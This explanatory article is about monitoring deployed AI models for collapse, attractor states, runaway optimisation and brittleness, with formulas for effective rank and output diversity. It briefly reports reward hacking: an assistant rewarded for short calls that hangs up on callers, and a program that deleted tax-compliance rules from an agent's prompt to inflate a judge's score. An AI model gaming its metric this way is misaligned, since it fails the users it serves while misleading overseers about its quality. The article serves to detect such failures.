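# Monitoring deployed AI models for representational collapse, runaway optimisation and brittleness

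## The failures, and the parts of a monitor

A deployed AI model is one that people or other programs already rely on, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers, a classifier that sorts medical scans, or an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) that repairs code. Developers test such systems before release, but the tests cover only a small part of what users later send. Monitoring continues the measurement after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word "monitoring" for any type of measurement on a system in at least partial operation. In a stricter sense, a monitor is a measurement taken repeatedly on a running system, with a baseline for comparison, a threshold for raising an alarm and a planned response.

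Ordinary software alarms go off when a program crashes or slows down, so they miss failures in which a model keeps answering fluently and at normal speed.

### Ways to fail while still running

Some failures are losses of variety. After an update, the bank's assistant, which sorts incoming messages, might treat "my card was stolen" and "my card was declined" as nearly the same and send both customers to the same queue. Or a thousand users might ask a chatbot for bakery names, and nearly all of them get the same three. People call both failures collapse, although they happen in different places and need different measurements.

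Other failures concern where a conversation or a run ends up. An attractor is a set of behaviours that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. A tutoring chatbot would have one if its long conversations drifted into mutual congratulation whatever their subject, and drifted back soon after the student asked a new question. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) looked for such end states by letting language models talk to copies of themselves. Each model's late replies settled into a region of their own. The endpoints varied with the topic, but by less than the distance to the nearest other model's region, and the pattern held when the experimenters replaced the supporter and opposer roles with two neutral discussants. These results establish that the models have habitual endpoints, but not that a conversation returns to its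 endpoint after a disturbance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) tests for that return by inserting text into the loop, and warns that a cluster which looks stable may be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt template.

Mode-locking is a narrower failure in which the model keeps repeating one pattern of behaviour even though the situation has changed. For example, a coding agent is mode-locked if it is still rerunning the same failing command ten minutes after somebody moved the file it needs.

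Runaway optimisation means pushing one measurable quantity past the point where more of it serves the goal. For example, a call centre that rewards its assistant for short calls may end up with an assistant that hangs up on callers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that during training the score keeps improving while actual quality levels off and then falls. It calls this a structural guarantee. The fitted curves it cites cannot establish a guarantee, but the pattern does recur across training methods and model sizes.

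The same thing can happen after release, without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the agent's score from an automated judge. One test case had an inverted label, so the agent lost points each time it correctly flagged a missing tax clause. The program then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task. If the team had used the judge once, instead of optimising against it, the bad label would have produced only one wrong score.

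Brittleness is a large change in behaviour after a small change in input or conditions that should not matter. For example, an assistant is brittle if it explains a refund policy correctly but gets it wrong when the question contains an extra space. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points, even in the largest models tested. Paraphrases written by a language model did much less harm and sometimes raised the scores of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Word-level changes hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as the open-weight models, but padding the prompt with extra text hardly affected it. A model can therefore be robust to one kind of irrelevant change and brittle under another, so a single test is weak evidence of how brittle it is overall.

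### Four things called collapse

A language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. Each list is a vector that serves as the model's representation of the input. Representational collapse happens when the vectors for different inputs come to occupy few directions, so that distinctions between the inputs disappear. The bank's confused assistant is an example. The standard way to count those directions is the effective rank, which is computed from how the variance of the vectors is spread across directions.

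In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes this as a side effect of alignment training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of diversity through the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage, and evaluated 13 models on 15 tasks with four measures of diversity. The larger drop came during fine-tuning on example answers in the models trained to reason step by step, and during training on pairs of better and worse answers in those trained to follow instructions. The study found that the loss was in the models' weights and that the format of written-out reasoning did not cause it.

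In one sense of the term, model collapse is a gradual loss of variety over several generations, as developers train each model on text that the previous one wrote. *Position* (2025), a paper on the term, found at least eight definitions in the literature, many of them implicit and some used side by side in one work. The strictest counts any rise in expected error on real data, compared with training on real data alone, while the most colloquial counts only a rapid and critical rise. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model that gets slightly worse from synthetic data has collapsed. A third definition, the disappearance or blurring of some of the distinct groups in the real data, overlaps with the second sense above, and *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that people sometimes call it mode collapse too.

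Neural collapse need not be a failure at all. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers late in training and found that the last-layer vectors of all the examples in a class draw together around the class average. They tracked this with the quantity

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

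where C is the number of classes, Σ_W measures the spread of vectors within classes, Σ_B measures the spread of the class averages, and the dagger marks a generalised inverse. The value falls as the clusters tighten relative to the distances between them. The classes stay apart, which is why good accuracy can accompany the process. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for the same geometry in language models, whose training meets none of the usual conditions for it, and found that the properties which develop with scale go together with better generalisation.

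Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, distinguish neural collapse, which occurs in representations, from loss of diversity, which occurs in outputs, and this difference matters for measurement. Monitors also need to distinguish neural collapse from representational collapse. The averages of ten classes, measured from their common centre, span at most nine directions, so a ten-class classifier in full neural collapse uses at most nine directions in its last layer, however wide that layer is. An alarm triggered by a low count of directions would go off even though the classifier was working well. A monitor should instead check whether the distinctions that the task needs are still present.

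### What can change when the weights do not

Most deployed language models do not learn while in use. Their weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same until somebody replaces them, so such a model performs the same arithmetic whenever it gets the same input. Its representations of a fixed set of test inputs therefore change only if the weights, their numerical precision, or the serving software or hardware change, and do not decay gradually with use.

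The arithmetic can vary slightly between runs, so the same question can produce slightly different activations. This happens because computers round, and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in language model services to this effect. A server processes requests in batches, and the number of other users at that moment determines the size of the batch, which affects the order of the additions.

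The differences start tiny but can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve set-ups (two types of graphics processor, two or four of them, three batch sizes) and found that 32-bit precision effectively removed the problem seen with the common 16-bit formats. It also found that reasoning models were affected most, because a rounding difference in an early word can change the whole chain of reasoning that follows.

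A monitor can send the same few hundred inputs to the model every day and compare the activations with those recorded at launch. A difference larger than the usual rounding noise means that somebody changed the model or its serving stack. The check works less well on live traffic, where the activations may shift because users have started asking about something else.

Behaviour can change in many more ways. It depends on the conversation so far, the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the tools an agent can call, and the people it interacts with. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding product. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle, and a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. Users noticed worse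 work, forgetfulness and repetition. The company confirmed that its programming interface and inference layer were unaffected, so a daily test of the model without the product around it would have given normal results throughout.

A firm that rents a model cannot be sure that the weights are still the ones it tested. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list silent updates by the provider as one obstacle to reproducing an incident. They also list reliably certifying which version answered a request as an open problem.

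### The parts of a monitor

For the coding agent that repeats itself, the *signal* is the data the monitor reads, here the log of the agent's commands. The *statistic* is a number computed from the signal, such as the share of the last twenty commands that exactly repeat an earlier one. The *baseline* is the statistic's usual range when the agent is working properly. If engineers checked a thousand runs that ended properly and found the share below 30 per cent in 99 per cent of them, they might set the *threshold* at 40 per cent. Their *response* when the share passes that threshold might be to pause the run and ask a person to look at it.

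A fault in one part can undermine the others. If the log records commands but not their results, a model that is sensibly polling (checking every minute whether a long job has finished) looks the same as one that is stuck. If nobody has the authority to carry out the response, the other parts are pointless. The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong. The Olmo 3 models lost their variety during training, so a baseline taken on the day of release would treat the narrowed output as normal, and the monitor would detect only later changes. To catch the earlier loss, an operator has to compare the model with something else, such as an earlier checkpoint or answers written by people.

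The simplest rule compares one value at a time with a threshold. Change-detection statistics add up small deviations over many observations, so they can catch a slow drift that never crosses the threshold in a single check.

### Who can read what

The usual terms for access are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but grey-box is ambiguous, so it is safer to state what the monitor can read. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses grey-box for limited access to the model's internals, including token probabilities and some activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but no access to the internals.

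The company that made a model can read its weights and activations, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. But activations exist only briefly during computation and operators rarely store them, so a monitor that needs them must compute its statistic while the model runs.

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers return a few of these probabilities with the answer. They greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. If the true probability is 10 per cent, an estimate from the text of 100 answers has a standard error of three percentage points, whereas a single request that returns token probabilities can give the figure directly if the answer is one token long. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use these probabilities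 to work out a model's size and architecture, which gives providers a reason to withhold them.

Most others see only a model's text and actions. A business that builds on a rented model has a rich record of behaviour in its own prompts, the replies and the tool calls. An outside evaluator or regulator often sees less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that most current third-party evaluations typically have access only to inputs and outputs. External evaluators can also have too little time to measure a lasting change. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with it before release, according to Charnock and colleagues.

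### Measuring the monitor's own errors

A false alarm is an alarm on a healthy system, and the false alarm rate is the share of checks on a healthy system that raise one. A miss is a failure that raises no alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a failure and the alarm. Reducing false alarms tends to increase misses and delay. If the engineers above wait for three high readings in a row before they pause an agent, they get fewer false alarms but add at least two checks to the delay.

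When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a service runs 10,000 checks a day, 20 of them on runs that really are stuck. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the staff receive 18 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is true.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of failures caught on the vertical axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. A service that can tolerate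 only one false alarm in a thousand checks has to operate at the far left of the curve, where a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 may catch very few failures. The AUC also doesn't measure how long a monitor takes to detect a failure.

The table pairs each failure with signals that might reveal it and the least access that would do.

| Failure | Candidate signals | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Representational collapse | Effective rank and separation of known categories, on a fixed test set | Activations |
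| Mode collapse | Variety among repeated answers to the same open question; concentration of probability on a few continuations | Text; token probabilities give a sharper estimate |
| Model collapse | Variety and error on rare cases, compared across successive versions | Text from each version; training records to establish the cause |
| Attractor trapping | Similar endpoints from different openings; return to the endpoint after a change of subject | Text and actions |
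| Mode-locking | Repeated phrases, commands or cycles that continue after the situation changes | Text and actions |
| Runaway optimisation | A rising score while a separate quality check, kept out of the optimisation, stalls or falls | Text and actions, plus the score |
| Brittleness | Changed answers when the same request arrives with typos, new spacing or different wording | Text; token probabilities can show a weakening preference before the answer flips |

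## Measuring collapse in a model's internal representations

To measure representational collapse, an engineer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model and records the activation vector at the same place for each prompt, such as the last token in the last layer. N prompts with vectors of d numbers each give a table X with N rows and d columns. In a large language model, d is usually in the thousands.

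The engineer then subtracts the average row from every row, so that only the differences between prompts remain, and computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N} X^{\top} X .$$

Each entry of C measures how strongly two of the d activations vary together across the prompts. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the vectors along one of those directions. Dividing λᵢ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives pᵢ, that direction's share of the variance. If the bank's assistant stops distinguishing stolen cards from declined ones, the vectors for the two kinds of message move closer together, and the direction that used to separate them loses most of its share.

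The simplest summary is the number of eigenvalues above zero, but rounding errors alone can make nearly every eigenvalue slightly positive. Researchers therefore use measures in which a direction with very little variance adds very little to the count.

### The formulas, and one example

The entropy-based effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, it equals k.

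RankMe has the same form but uses the singular values σᵢ of the table itself, with shares σᵢ / Σσⱼ. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, credit the measure to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. In a centred table, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes unequal shares more equal, so on centred data RankMe is never lower than the eigenvalue version.

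The participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Because it squares the shares, the largest directions dominate it.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, wanted a score between 0 and 1 that would allow comparisons between models of different widths. Their definition starts from the distance between the model's eigenvalues and a perfectly even set, but it simplifies to

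$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

αReQ describes how steeply the eigenvalues fall. It assumes that the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), and estimates α by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. With α = 0 all directions have equal variance, and with α = 1 the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), vision networks of several designs followed such a law in their intermediate layers, and networks with α near 1 tended to do better on later tasks. The estimate depends on which eigenvalues go into the fit. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, use those from the tenth up to 90 per cent of the width, and warn that the choice of range can bias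 the result.

Suppose a representation has four directions, with variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy of these shares is about 0.168, and exp(0.168) is about 1.18. RankMe uses the square roots of the shares, which are about 0.985, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives new shares of about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and the exponential of their entropy is about 2.23. The participation ratio is 1 / (0.9409 + 0.0003), or about 1.06.

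| Spectrum | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | RankMe (singular values) | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 directions with α = 1 | about 430 | about 3,140 | about 48 | 0.01 |

An alarm set to go off below 2 would do so for the second spectrum under the eigenvalue formula but not under RankMe. In the last row, which is closer to the size of a real language model, the largest count is 65 times the smallest. A threshold from one paper is therefore meaningless under a different formula, and the name a paper gives its measure doesn't reliably identify the formula. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports "RankMe" but computes it from eigenvalues.

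### Choices that change the reading

Garrido and colleagues define RankMe on the raw table, without subtracting the average, and whether the average is subtracted can matter as much as the formula. Suppose the variance is equal in four directions, but all the vectors also share a large offset in a fifth direction, which accounts for 96 per cent of their total squared length. If the average isn't subtracted, the fifth direction has a share of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, so the participation ratio drops from 4 to about 1.1. If the offset later shrinks, the ratio rises even though the model distinguishes its inputs no better than before.

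Rudman and colleagues found such an offset in GPT-2, an early language model whose average vector has entries ranging from about −32 to 198. They also showed that the offset distorts the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors, an older measure that had led other researchers to conclude that language models squeeze their representations into a narrow cone. IsoScore, which ignores the offset, was below 0.18 in every layer of the four small language models they tested, and it did not fall significantly in the deeper layers. A low score on its own is therefore normal for a working language model.

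The number of prompts sets a ceiling, because N centred vectors can span at most N − 1 directions. It also biases readings well below the ceiling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for the participation ratio:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{prompts}} + \frac{1}{\text{neurons}} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

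The formula holds when all three numbers are large and the vectors have similar lengths. A monitor that reads every neuron in a layer can treat the whole layer as its target and drop the middle term. If the true value for the layer is 100, then 200 prompts give a reading of about 67 and 2,000 prompts give about 95. A small sample also hides part of a decline. When the true value halves to 50, the reading from 200 prompts falls from 67 to 40, a drop of 40 per cent instead of 50. The bias arises because the standard calculation includes terms that pair a prompt with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over distinct prompts and neurons.

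Noise has the opposite effect. It adds a little variance in every direction, which makes the spectrum look more even. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averaged each vector over several contexts, and the variance that caused this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. A raw comparison between those runs could have reflected the noise more than the models. To correct for this, *Through the Looking Glass* split the contexts into two halves and computed the covariance between the halves, because independent noise in one half is uncorrelated with noise in the other.

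Estimates of how many prompts are enough vary. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images, Li and colleagues say they need about 10,000 samples, and Rudman and colleagues recommend orders of magnitude more points than dimensions. A few hundred daily inputs are enough to detect a change in the weights but too few to estimate a language model's rank. They can still show a relative change in rank if the prompts stay exactly the same.

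The rank also depends on what the prompts are about. A set of only refund questions would give a low rank even in a healthy assistant, and adding questions about mortgages and fraud would raise it.

The measurement also depends on which vector is used. Li and colleagues take the last token's vector at the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from it and it draws on the whole prompt. In a chat product, however, every prompt may end with the same template marker, so the last-token vectors may be more alike than the messages are. Averaging over all tokens avoids that, but it gives a long polite preamble more weight than the few words that determine the answer. Li and colleagues saw the same broad pattern at intermediate layers as at the last one, which suggests that trends depend less on the layer than absolute values do. An operator still has to fix the layer and the pooling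 method (how token vectors are combined into one) before recording a baseline.

### Whether a low rank is a bad sign

The idea that a higher rank is better comes mainly from studies of image models trained without labels. Garrido and colleagues examined 110 such models, trained with five methods, and found that among models trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe usually did better on later classification tasks. They advised against using RankMe to compare different methods. For one method, the model that performed best on a set of car photographs did not have the highest rank, so they describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Arputharaj and colleagues later tested 260 vision models on six data sets and found that the reliability of every label-free measure they examined, including RankMe and αReQ, depended on the model's architecture and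 training.

In one reinforcement learning study, a low rank accompanied serious failure. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an agent by trial and error and discourages large changes to the agent's behaviour in any one update. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), the representations of PPO agents playing Atari games collapsed anyway. When two game situations have nearly the same vector, an update meant for one also changes the agent's behaviour in the other, so PPO's safeguard against large changes stops working as the representations collapse. The collapsed agents could no longer act differently in different situations, and they had lost so much of their ability to learn that they did not recover with further training.

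In language models, effective rank can fall while performance improves. Li and colleagues studied the publicly released training checkpoints of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they fed the model 15,000 passages of web text and computed the effective rank and αReQ. Training loss fell fairly steadily, but the rank went through three phases. It collapsed rapidly while the developers were still raising the learning rate. It then grew two- to threefold, while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. In the third phase, the variance again concentrated in fewer directions, and the Pythia models made most of their gains on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. The larger OLMo-2 model may have gone through more rounds of expansion and compression after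 that.

The early collapse coincides with bad output. After 1,000 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model completed one prompt by repeating the word "dark" until the output ended, while a checkpoint from late in training wrote coherent sentences. But a model at step 1,000 has learned very little, so the example cannot separate the effect of low rank from that of too little training.

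The later compression is stronger evidence against treating low rank as damage. Across checkpoints of six models, accuracy on SciQ, a science quiz, correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. Training time alone could produce this correlation, since accuracy rises and rank falls over most of the run, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Even so, the models got better at the quiz while their rank was falling, so a falling rank does not always mean that a model is failing.

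Post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) raised the rank at some stages and lowered it at others. In Tülu 3.1, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on example answers and training on pairs of better and worse answers both raised it. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers then lowered it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this last stage made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. The lower rank therefore came with better results for users who ask once or a few times, and worse results for those who sample hundreds of answers to find a good one.

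Effective rank is also a poor proxy for the diversity of a model's outputs. The study of Olmo 3 described earlier found that output diversity fell during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on answer pairs, the two stages that raised effective rank in Tülu. The results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give no reason to expect effective rank and output diversity to move together.

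In the same paper, Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the representations of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and its SciQ accuracy hardly changed (0.849 against 0.838). When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225, about what guessing among four options would give. The information needed to answer the questions therefore extends well beyond the directions that dominate the participation ratio. RankMe gives more weight to directions with less variance, which makes it a better candidate for detecting their loss, although it also gives more weight to noise.

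A high rank can also be misleading. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image encoders on synthetic pictures generated from three known quantities, two describing shape and one describing energy. At each checkpoint he tested how accurately a linear formula could recover the three quantities from the encoder's vectors. In nine of ten runs the accuracy rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. RankMe rose over the same period. RankMe also rose in 11 of 13 declining runs after he subtracted the average vector, so the shrinking of that vector explains only part of the effect.

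Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, and eight of them looked better in the runs that declined than in the runs that did not. Even the best combination of signal and alarm rule, chosen with hindsight, raised the alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) in only 9 of 26 declines. The encoders had lost one combination of the three quantities and kept the others readable. Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread, so it can rise while one distinction disappears. The evidence comes from one image generator and one main training method, and a different method (a masked autoencoder) produced no decline on the same pictures. These results cannot show how often large models fail this way, but they do show that effective rank can rise in a model that is getting worse.

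### The topological Collapse Index

Effective rank ignores how the vectors cluster, and some researchers have tried to measure their shape more directly. In *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, Kalinowski (2026) links each vector to its nearest neighbours and fills in a triangle or larger cell wherever all its points are linked to each other. The Betti numbers β₀, β₁ and β₂ count the separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces in the resulting structure. After each epoch, the method updates the structure only around the vectors that moved most.

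The Collapse Index combines six quantities:

$$CI = 0.05\,(\Delta\beta_0 + \Delta\beta_1 + \Delta\beta_2) + 0.3\,\chi - 0.4\,R + 0.15\,B .$$

The Δβ terms are the decreases in the three Betti numbers. The churn χ is the share of the structure's essential cells that have changed since the last epoch. R is the typical number of links between a loop and the nearest change, so a low R means the loops are fragile. The footprint B is the share of the underlying calculation that the update had to redo. Kalinowski standardised each quantity within a training run and set the weights by intuition.

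He tested the index on models that learn dated facts from knowledge graphs, and on three small text encoders during 30 epochs of training to rate how similar two sentences are. On the text encoders, the index moved an average of 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, but the results varied widely between encoders. For sbert-base, an encoder already suited to comparing sentences, a rising index tended to precede a fall in performance, with average correlations between −0.06 and −0.58 depending on the layer. For bert-base, the averages ran from +0.31 to +0.59, so a rising index tended to precede an improvement, and an operator who relied on it would have stopped training at the wrong moments.

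On the knowledge graphs, the index outperformed IsoScore in only 30 per cent of the experiments and roughly matched it in another 40 per cent. Kalinowski acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the choice of layer and the number of neighbours. The strongest correlation, −0.91, came from the best of many combinations of settings, and an operator would have to choose settings before knowing which combination works.

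It is also uncertain whether the index detected collapse. Kalinowski writes that IsoScore tended to rise with the index while task performance fell. By definition, a rising IsoScore means that variance is becoming more even across directions, which is the opposite of a collapse into a few. Also, if the standardisation uses the average and spread of the whole run, the index at epoch 5 depends on what happens at epoch 25, so nobody could calculate it while monitoring a run in progress.

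### What carries over to a deployed model

The studies that tracked rank over time all did so during training, while the weights were changing. Most deployed models have frozen weights, so a daily chart of effective rank on a fixed set of prompts should stay flat until somebody changes the model or its serving stack. Until then, the Collapse Index would have nothing to measure, because none of the vectors would move. Effective rank is also a weak test for detecting such a change, because an update could rotate all the vectors, or replace one distinction with another, without changing any eigenvalue. Methods such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the old and new vectors directly, without first reducing each model to a single count.

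Systems that keep learning after deployment are an exception. A game-playing or trading agent that still trains on its own experience could collapse as the PPO agents did, and operators would need to check the rank of its representations often enough to catch the collapse before it becomes irreversible.

For most operators, these measurements are most useful when a model is updated. They can run the same prompts through the old and new versions, using the same layer, pooling and formula, and compare the two readings. The expected change depends on what the developers did in the update. The Tülu results suggest that a lower rank is normal after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so an alarm triggered by any fall would go off after a successful update. No study here provides a threshold that separates healthy compression from damage.

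The effective rank on live traffic will also drop if half the bank's customers write about the same payment error one morning. To check for this, an operator could run the same messages through a stored copy of the earlier version. If the rank drops there too, the drop comes from the messages rather than from a change in the model.

Effective rank also changes very little when a model loses a single distinction. In the table's example with 4,096 directions, deleting the fiftieth direction lowers the participation ratio from 48.1 to 47.9, a change that a slightly different set of prompts could easily produce. That direction might be the one that separates stolen cards from declined ones. To check whether each version still separates them, the bank can train a simple classifier on vectors from labelled examples of both, then compare the classifiers' accuracy on messages they have not seen,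 as Kakati did with his synthetic pictures. Each version needs a new classifier, because an old one may fail only because the same information now lies along a different direction. The bank should also check each important pair of categories separately, since an average over fifty pairs would barely change if one pair became impossible to tell apart.

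## Measuring loss of variety in a model's outputs

Businesses that rent a model can measure the variety of its answers by asking the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and comparing the answers. Most of these businesses cannot read the model's activations, and the effective rank of those activations would be a poor measure of variety in the answers anyway.

The monitor has to separate open questions from closed ones. If a hundred customers ask the bank's assistant what a late payment costs, all of them should get the same figure, and any variety means somebody got a wrong one. If they ask for a fun way to save for a holiday, a hundred identical suggestions show a lack of variety. Average variety across both kinds of question could stay level while the quoted fees start to vary and the suggestions become uniform. Some questions fall in between. A request to roll an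 imaginary 20-sided die has no single right answer, but ten fair rolls give about eight different numbers on average, so eight is a healthy result.

### Measures of wording

If the provider returns token probabilities, an operator can compute the entropy of the model's choice at each step:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v ,$$

where p_v is the probability of token v. The exponential of H is an effective number of choices. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, H is 0.325 and the effective number is 1.38. Monitors usually average H over all the tokens in an answer. If the provider returns only the few likeliest tokens, part of the sum is missing.

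Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the model picks a token. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective number rises to 1.75. At T = 0.5, it falls to 1.07. Another common setting, top-p, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their probabilities reach p, and drops the rest. With a top-p of 0.9, the second token would never appear. If an engineer lowers either setting, the model can appear to have collapsed even though its weights haven't changed.

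Averaging entropy over a long answer can hide a loss of variety. For example, a model asked for a metaphor may choose between "river" and "thief" at a single token. If it used to pick each word half the time and now always picks "river", the entropy at that token falls from 0.69 to 0, but the average over a 300-token answer falls by only about 0.002.

The other wording measures need only text. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of such sequences. It falls as the amount of text grows, because common phrases repeat. If a model drew from 2,000 equally likely word pairs, distinct-2 would be about 0.98 for a sample of 100 pairs, 0.63 for 2,000 and 0.20 for 10,000, with no change in the model. An operator should therefore compare samples with the same number of words, or an update that makes answers longer will look like a loss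 of variety.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means low variety. The value also rises with the number of answers compared, because each answer has more chances to match another.

Raising the temperature affects both measures because it flattens the distribution the model samples from, which brings in rarer words. Neither measure detects paraphrases. For example, "Set up a standing order on payday" and "have the money leave your account when your salary arrives" give the same advice but share no word pairs.

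### Measures of meaning

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count distinct meanings instead. Their benchmark includes 100 curated prompts that call for varied answers, including the 20-sided die prompt. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which used the benchmark, they annotated 1,100 pairs of answers and defined distinct_k as the number of groups that k answers form when equivalent answers are put together. The count depends on k, because an idea that the model gives 1 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in ten answers and about a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

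The count also does not reflect how common each idea is. If nine answers out of ten suggest a standing order and one suggests a savings jar, distinct_10 is 2, the same as for an even split. The Vendi score does reflect these shares. It is calculated from a matrix K of the similarities between every pair of n answers, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy, the same formula as for effective rank.

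For example, ten answers can be compared in pairs, with a similarity of 1 if two answers express the same idea and 0 if they don't. If all ten express the same idea, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. Two groups of five give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. A nine-to-one split gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.38.

In practice the similarities usually come from an embedding model, a separate model that turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Different answers to one question are rarely close to perpendicular, since they share a topic and a style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a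 median similarity of about 0.7 between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. That lowers the Vendi score considerably:

| Ten answers | Score if different ideas have similarity 0 | Score if different ideas have similarity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All the same idea | 1 | 1 |
| Nine and one | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Five and five | 2 | 1.53 |
| Ten different ideas | 10 | 3.24 |

A score of 3 could mean three ideas under one similarity measure and nearly ten under another. If the company behind the embedding model updates it, the scores will shift even if the assistant hasn't changed, so an operator needs to keep a fixed copy of the embedding model. Length can also affect the score, because a greeting and a disclaimer in every answer make the vectors more alike. Temperature affects the score by changing how often the rarer ideas appear.

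None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers, so random words would score as highly varied. NoveltyBench has a separate quality measure based on a hypothetical user who reads one answer after another and asks for the next with a fixed probability. An operator also needs some check on quality, because a rise in variety may only mean that the temperature is too high for the model to write coherently.

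### What current models show

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that their outputs varied significantly less than those of human writers. Larger models often had less variety than smaller ones from the same family, so switching to a more capable model can make answers less varied even if they improve on other tests.

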